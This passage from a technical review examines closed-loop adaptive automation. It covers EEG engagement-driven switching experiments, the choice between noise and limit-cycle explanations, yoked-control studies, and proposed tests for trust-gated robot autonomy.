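Designers using a probability gate therefore need to check the estimator's probabilities. They could take the moments when the estimator gave about a 90% chance that trust was above 60, and count how often the operator's rating for those moments was above 60. If this happened only 70% of the time, a rule requiring a 90% chance would put the robot in full autonomy too often.

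## What closed-loop experiments show

Published experiments that vary only the delay, noise or averaging window of a trust-gated loop are hard to find, and none of the systems described so far was tested this way. The closest evidence comes from experiments that switched a task between manual and automatic control according to the operator's brain activity. These loops measure engagement (how alert and involved the operator is) rather than trust, so applying the results to trust is an inference. But they have the same parts as an on/off trust gate: noisy readings, an average over a time window, a switching rule, and two modes that may each change the signal.

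### Loops driven by engagement

Researchers at NASA developed the method to work out how pilots and automation should divide a task. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of calculating engagement from EEG recordings. The best was the power of beta waves divided by the combined power of alpha and theta waves. Beta waves are fast and dominate when a person is alert, while the slower alpha and theta waves grow stronger with relaxation and drowsiness.

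With negative feedback, the computer took over a tracking task when the index rose and handed it back when the index fell. If steering by hand raises engagement and watching lowers it, each mode reverses the change in the index that triggered it, as happens to trust on hard ground in the running example. Positive feedback used the opposite rule, so each mode should push the index further in the same direction, as on easy ground. In six people, negative feedback produced more switches, while positive feedback produced longer spells in each mode, with more variation in their length.

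Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students, who used a joystick for the tracking task. The software averaged the index over 40 seconds, updated it every two seconds, and set the mode according to whether it was rising or falling. Each student completed three 16-minute trials, in which positive and negative feedback alternated every four minutes. Twelve students used the index that Pope and colleagues had preferred, and the rest used one of two others.

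Only the preferred index gave consistently more switches under negative feedback. The other two gave inconsistent counts that tended to be higher under positive feedback. Across all three indices, the type of feedback had no significant overall effect. The window, update rate and switching rule were the same in all three groups, so a loop's behaviour depends on whether the signal responds to the mode as well as on how the gate works.

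Tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, a difference of 8%. These figures cover only periods of manual control, and technical problems limited them to 18 of the students. The improvement did not differ significantly between the indices, although only one index produced more switches under negative feedback. With six students per index this is a weak test, but it gives little reason to think the extra switching caused the better tracking.

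The improvement has held up in later work. In *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) found better tracking under negative feedback whether the slope of the index or its absolute level set the mode. In another of their experiments, negative feedback produced more switches mainly when the electrodes were over the front of the head, but electrode position did not affect tracking.

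### Why frequent switching counted as success

Pope and colleagues judged their indices by whether operation was "stable" under negative feedback and "unstable" under positive feedback. They took frequent, regular switching as a sign of stability, although a trust-gated robot that changed mode several times a minute would look faulty.

This is partly because the experiment tested the signal. If the mode had no effect on the index, reversing the rule would not change the number of switches. A large difference therefore shows that the index responds to what the operator is doing. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, describe the expected pattern for a good index under negative feedback as "stable short-cycle oscillation".

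The researchers also wanted to control engagement, and the mode was only a way to do that. A thermostat keeps a room at a fairly steady temperature by switching a heater on and off every few minutes, and few people would call the room unstable. Similarly, a gate with two modes can hold engagement near its baseline only by alternating between them. The result is a limit cycle, and a small one is about the best an on/off controller can achieve when neither mode suits the operator permanently.

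Similarly, in the running example with a very prompt estimate, trust is steady but the robot's behaviour is not. Whether this counts as success depends on how much harm the switching does. The EEG researchers considered some switching desirable because earlier studies had found that short returns to manual control helped people notice when automation failed. A remote operator who has to take over half the driving every few seconds may not benefit in this way.

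Comparing positive and negative feedback is still a useful test for trust gates. In a simulator, designers could run a gate with each type of feedback, using the same operators. If reversing the rule leaves the number of mode changes the same, either the robot's mode does not affect the trust estimate or noise hides its effect.

### How many of the switches were noise

With a perfect signal, a positive feedback loop would soon settle in one mode. In the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, each of 12 people had their tracking task controlled by their own EEG. Under positive feedback, the loop still changed mode an average of 51 times in 16 minutes, compared with 69 under negative feedback. Most of the switches therefore probably came from something other than the feedback, such as random variation in the EEG or changes in alertness unrelated to the mode.

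A simple calculation supports this. The gate compared a 20-second average of the index, updated every two seconds, with each person's average at rest. Suppose that the mode has no effect on the EEG, and that the two-second readings vary independently around the resting average. Each window then shares nine of its ten readings with the one before, so the correlation between successive averages is 0.9. Two values with this correlation fall on opposite sides of the threshold with probability

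arccos(0.9)/π ≈ 0.14

With 480 updates in 16 minutes, noise alone would produce about 69 switches, the number observed under negative feedback. The exact match is partly luck, because neighbouring EEG readings tend to be similar, which reduces the count. But participants spent roughly equal time in the two modes, as they would if the readings were centred on the threshold.

A limit cycle could produce a similar number without any noise. The evidence behind each decision is about 11 seconds old on average, 10 from the window and one from waiting for the next update. The loop switches about every 11 seconds if engagement responds to the mode at once, and about every 22 seconds if engagement rises or falls slowly and steadily. The table shows how both kinds of switching depend on the window.

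| Averaging window | Switches in 16 minutes from noise alone | Switches in 16 minutes from a noiseless limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 69 | 44 to 87 |
| 40 s | 49 | 23 to 46 |
| 80 s | 34 | 12 to 23 |

Counting switches at one window length cannot show whether they are false switches caused by noise or part of a limit cycle, but comparing the counts at two window lengths might. Doubling the window roughly halves the switching in a limit cycle but reduces switching from noise by only about 30%. The same test would work for a trust estimate based on a moving average, as long as the window causes most of the delay.

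Prinzel and colleagues also report the average index in each mode. Under negative feedback, it was about 8 during manual control and between 11 and 12 during automatic control. Under positive feedback, the values were almost exactly reversed. The researchers take this to confirm that the loop behaved as expected, but the switching rule would produce the same pattern even if the mode had no effect on the EEG. Negative feedback selects automatic control whenever the index is high, so the average during automatic control has to be high. If negative feedback had kept engagement close to its baseline, the two averages should have been closer together than under positive feedback, but there was hardly any difference in the gap. The significant difference between 69 and 51 switches is better evidence that the mode affected the EEG, though the effect may have been small.

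Freeman saw a similar anomaly in the earlier experiment. Beta and theta power differed between the modes by more than they should have under negative feedback, and he suggested that the slope rule might be the cause. Prinzel and colleagues criticise that rule because it can automate the task when engagement is rising but still low.

The slope rule may also undo the benefit of averaging. If the software compares each 40-second average with the one before it, the direction of change depends only on two noisy two-second readings, the newest and the one that has just dropped out, however long the window is. With independent readings, noise alone would change the mode about every four seconds. A trust gate that reacts to whether trust is rising or falling would have the same weakness, so it would need to measure the slope over a longer period.

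Freeman wrote that the window length, the update rate and the size of change that should trigger a switch still needed testing. Prinzel and colleagues used a window half as long as his, but they also replaced the slope rule with a fixed threshold, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of window length. They cite 1997 work by Hadley and others on the fixed-threshold version, but this line of research seems to lack a direct comparison of window lengths.

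### Whether frequent switching harms the operator

Experiments with fixed schedules can show the effect of switching by itself, because the operator's state does not affect when control switches. Prinzel and colleagues review two of them. In one, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) asked six pilots to perform tracking, fuel-management and monitoring tasks at three levels of tracking difficulty. The tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control in cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Tracking was best with the 15-second cycle, and workload did not differ significantly between the three cycle lengths.

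Hadley and colleagues (1998) tested the same cycle lengths with nine people, who tracked a target while listening for occasional high-pitched tones. Tracking was again best with 15-second cycles, but participants also rated their workload higher. In the seconds after each change of mode, their brain responses to the tones were later and weaker than with the longer cycles, which suggests they had less attention to spare. The researchers concluded that people tracked better because they worked harder.

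With so few participants, the difference in workload results between the two experiments may not mean much. The tracking error could also have been lower with short cycles even if people steered no better. If the automation keeps the target near the centre, each period of manual control starts with a small error, and a short period gives the error less time to grow. An operator who takes over a robot on a slope does not get the same small starting error.

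The benefits of switching may also depend on the task. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) cite an experiment in which adaptive switching improved performance at very low or very high workload, but worsened performance at levels in between.

These experiments concern the drawbacks of switching modes and provide little evidence about swings in trust, because the modes changed too quickly for trust to move far. In the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, the loop switched modes about every 14 seconds under negative feedback. In the running example, trust that starts at 60 moves only about two points in that time. None of the fixed-schedule studies used a cycle longer than 60 seconds.

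### Switching on another person's schedule

If people do better with an adaptive loop than with fixed automation, the reason could be that the loop responds to them or simply that the task keeps changing. To separate these explanations, researchers use yoked controls, who receive the exact schedule of mode changes that another person's EEG produced, regardless of their own EEG.

An operator in a yoked control condition experiences the mode switches a gate would make if its trust estimate were completely uninformative. The number, length and order of the periods in each mode are realistic, but their timing is unrelated to that operator. This is probably the closest existing test of what happens to trust gating when delay or noise makes the estimate worthless.

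Prinzel and colleagues compared 12 people whose own EEG controlled the task with 12 yoked controls and 12 others who received a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone completed one trial based on negative feedback and one based on positive feedback, counting high-pitched tones while they tracked the target.

| Group | Average tracking error | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own EEG | 8.55 | 63.7 |
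| Yoked to another person | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random times | 10.45 | 88.5 |

Tracking error was 29% higher when someone else's EEG set the schedule. The first group's advantage came from the negative-feedback trial. If the other two groups did equally well in both of their trials, the reported averages imply that the first group's error was about 5.2 under negative feedback and 11.9 under positive feedback. In that case, a gate that responded to the operator in the wrong direction would have been no better than one that did not respond.

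Among the yoked controls, workload did not differ significantly between the schedules with 69 and 51 switches. Within this narrow range, the timing of the switches seems to have mattered more than their number.

Two other experiments did not find the same advantage. *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (Freeman, 2000) describes one in which people watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and looked for occasional longer ones. The loop changed how often the lines appeared instead of switching between manual and automatic control. Under negative feedback, the rate rose from 20 to 60 pairs a minute when engagement was low and fell to six when engagement was high. The software again used a 20-second window, updated every two seconds.

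People in the negative-feedback group and their yoked controls performed alike. By the end, both groups were detecting more of the longer lines than the positive-feedback group, whose detection rate had dropped below half. The rate for that group's yoked controls had also dropped below half. Freeman suggests that the sequence of task changes may itself have produced arousal that helped people perform. If so, the same schedule would work for anyone, and measuring each person's EEG would add nothing. Each group had only ten people, and Freeman calls for a replication.

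The switching also affected the signal that controlled it. In a group that saw 60 pairs a minute throughout, the engagement index stayed between 5.7 and 5.9. When the rate kept changing, the index ranged from about 7 to 9. A gate calibrated on steady behaviour could give a wrong reading of the operator once the gate starts switching. A trust gate that relies on gaze or skin conductance might have the same problem.

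In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested 40 students on a more complex set of tasks. For half of the students, their own EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control, and the other half were yoked controls. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of performance, but students prone to complacency about automation understood the situation better when their own EEG controlled the switching.

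In a second experiment, half of the participants could press a button to get ten seconds of automation, and the other half received automation on the schedules those presses produced. The participants with the button did worse on a resource-management task and reported more workload, apparently because deciding when to switch takes effort. This supports automatic gating but not any particular signal for it, since the participants without the button did better on a schedule that was not based on their own state.

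The yoked experiments don't establish that a loop has to follow the individual operator. The experiment that found a clear benefit used one simple tracking task and groups of 12, while the one with groups of 20 found no effect on performance. The tasks differ too much to say which result would apply to a robot operator. A noisy estimate may do less harm than expected, because a well-chosen schedule of changes can be useful even when its timing is wrong for the person.

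### Loops closed on trust

Experiments with trust-adaptive robots have tested whether adaptation improves results, but they provide little evidence about timing. Neither Li and Zhang's study of rescue robots nor the grocery-shelf study by Mangalindan and colleagues included people whose robot changed its behaviour on another operator's schedule. The benefits could therefore come partly from the changes in behaviour themselves, as in the vigilance experiment, rather than from matching them to each operator's trust.

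The grocery-shelf robot updates its trust estimate after each object, so the estimate's delay depends on the pace of the task. If a supervisor stopped every attempt at a hard object, the robot would ask for help a few times, try again, and be stopped again. This pattern would look like a limit cycle in a log, and faster updates would not prevent it.

Xu and Dudek's trust-seeking robots react faster. They briefly change their behaviour when OPTIMo estimates that the supervisor has lost trust. OPTIMo typically updates its estimate every three seconds, so the software adds little delay compared with the minutes over which trust changes. Keeping the change in behaviour brief also limits how long a single wrong estimate can affect the supervisor, although a noisy estimate could still trigger changes too often.

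In later work, Akash and colleagues used estimates of trust to adjust how much information a decision aid gives its user. This loop does not change the machine's autonomy, so it cannot alternate between driving modes. The amount of information could still swing back and forth if the estimate were late or noisy, but an unnecessary explanation takes a few seconds to read, whereas an unnecessary handover can leave an operator steering on bad ground.

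An experiment on delay could combine the methods of the EEG studies with a trust gate. Researchers could add a delay of 30 seconds to the gate for some operators and 120 seconds for others, and record trust separately. Under the assumptions of the running example, the shorter delay would produce about 18 mode changes in 16 minutes, while the longer one would produce about five and make trust swing almost three times as far. Adding random noise to the estimate without extra delay should increase the number of mode changes but not widen the swings in trust. Each operator would also need a yoked partner who saw the same changes in the robot's behaviour. If the partners' trust rose and fell in the same way, this would show that the robot's mode drives trust, which any cycle of this kind requires.

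Such sessions would have to be longer than most described here. With a delay of 120 seconds, a full cycle takes about six minutes, so a 16-minute trial would contain fewer than three. An hour-long session would contain about ten, enough to tell a regular cycle from a run of false switches.
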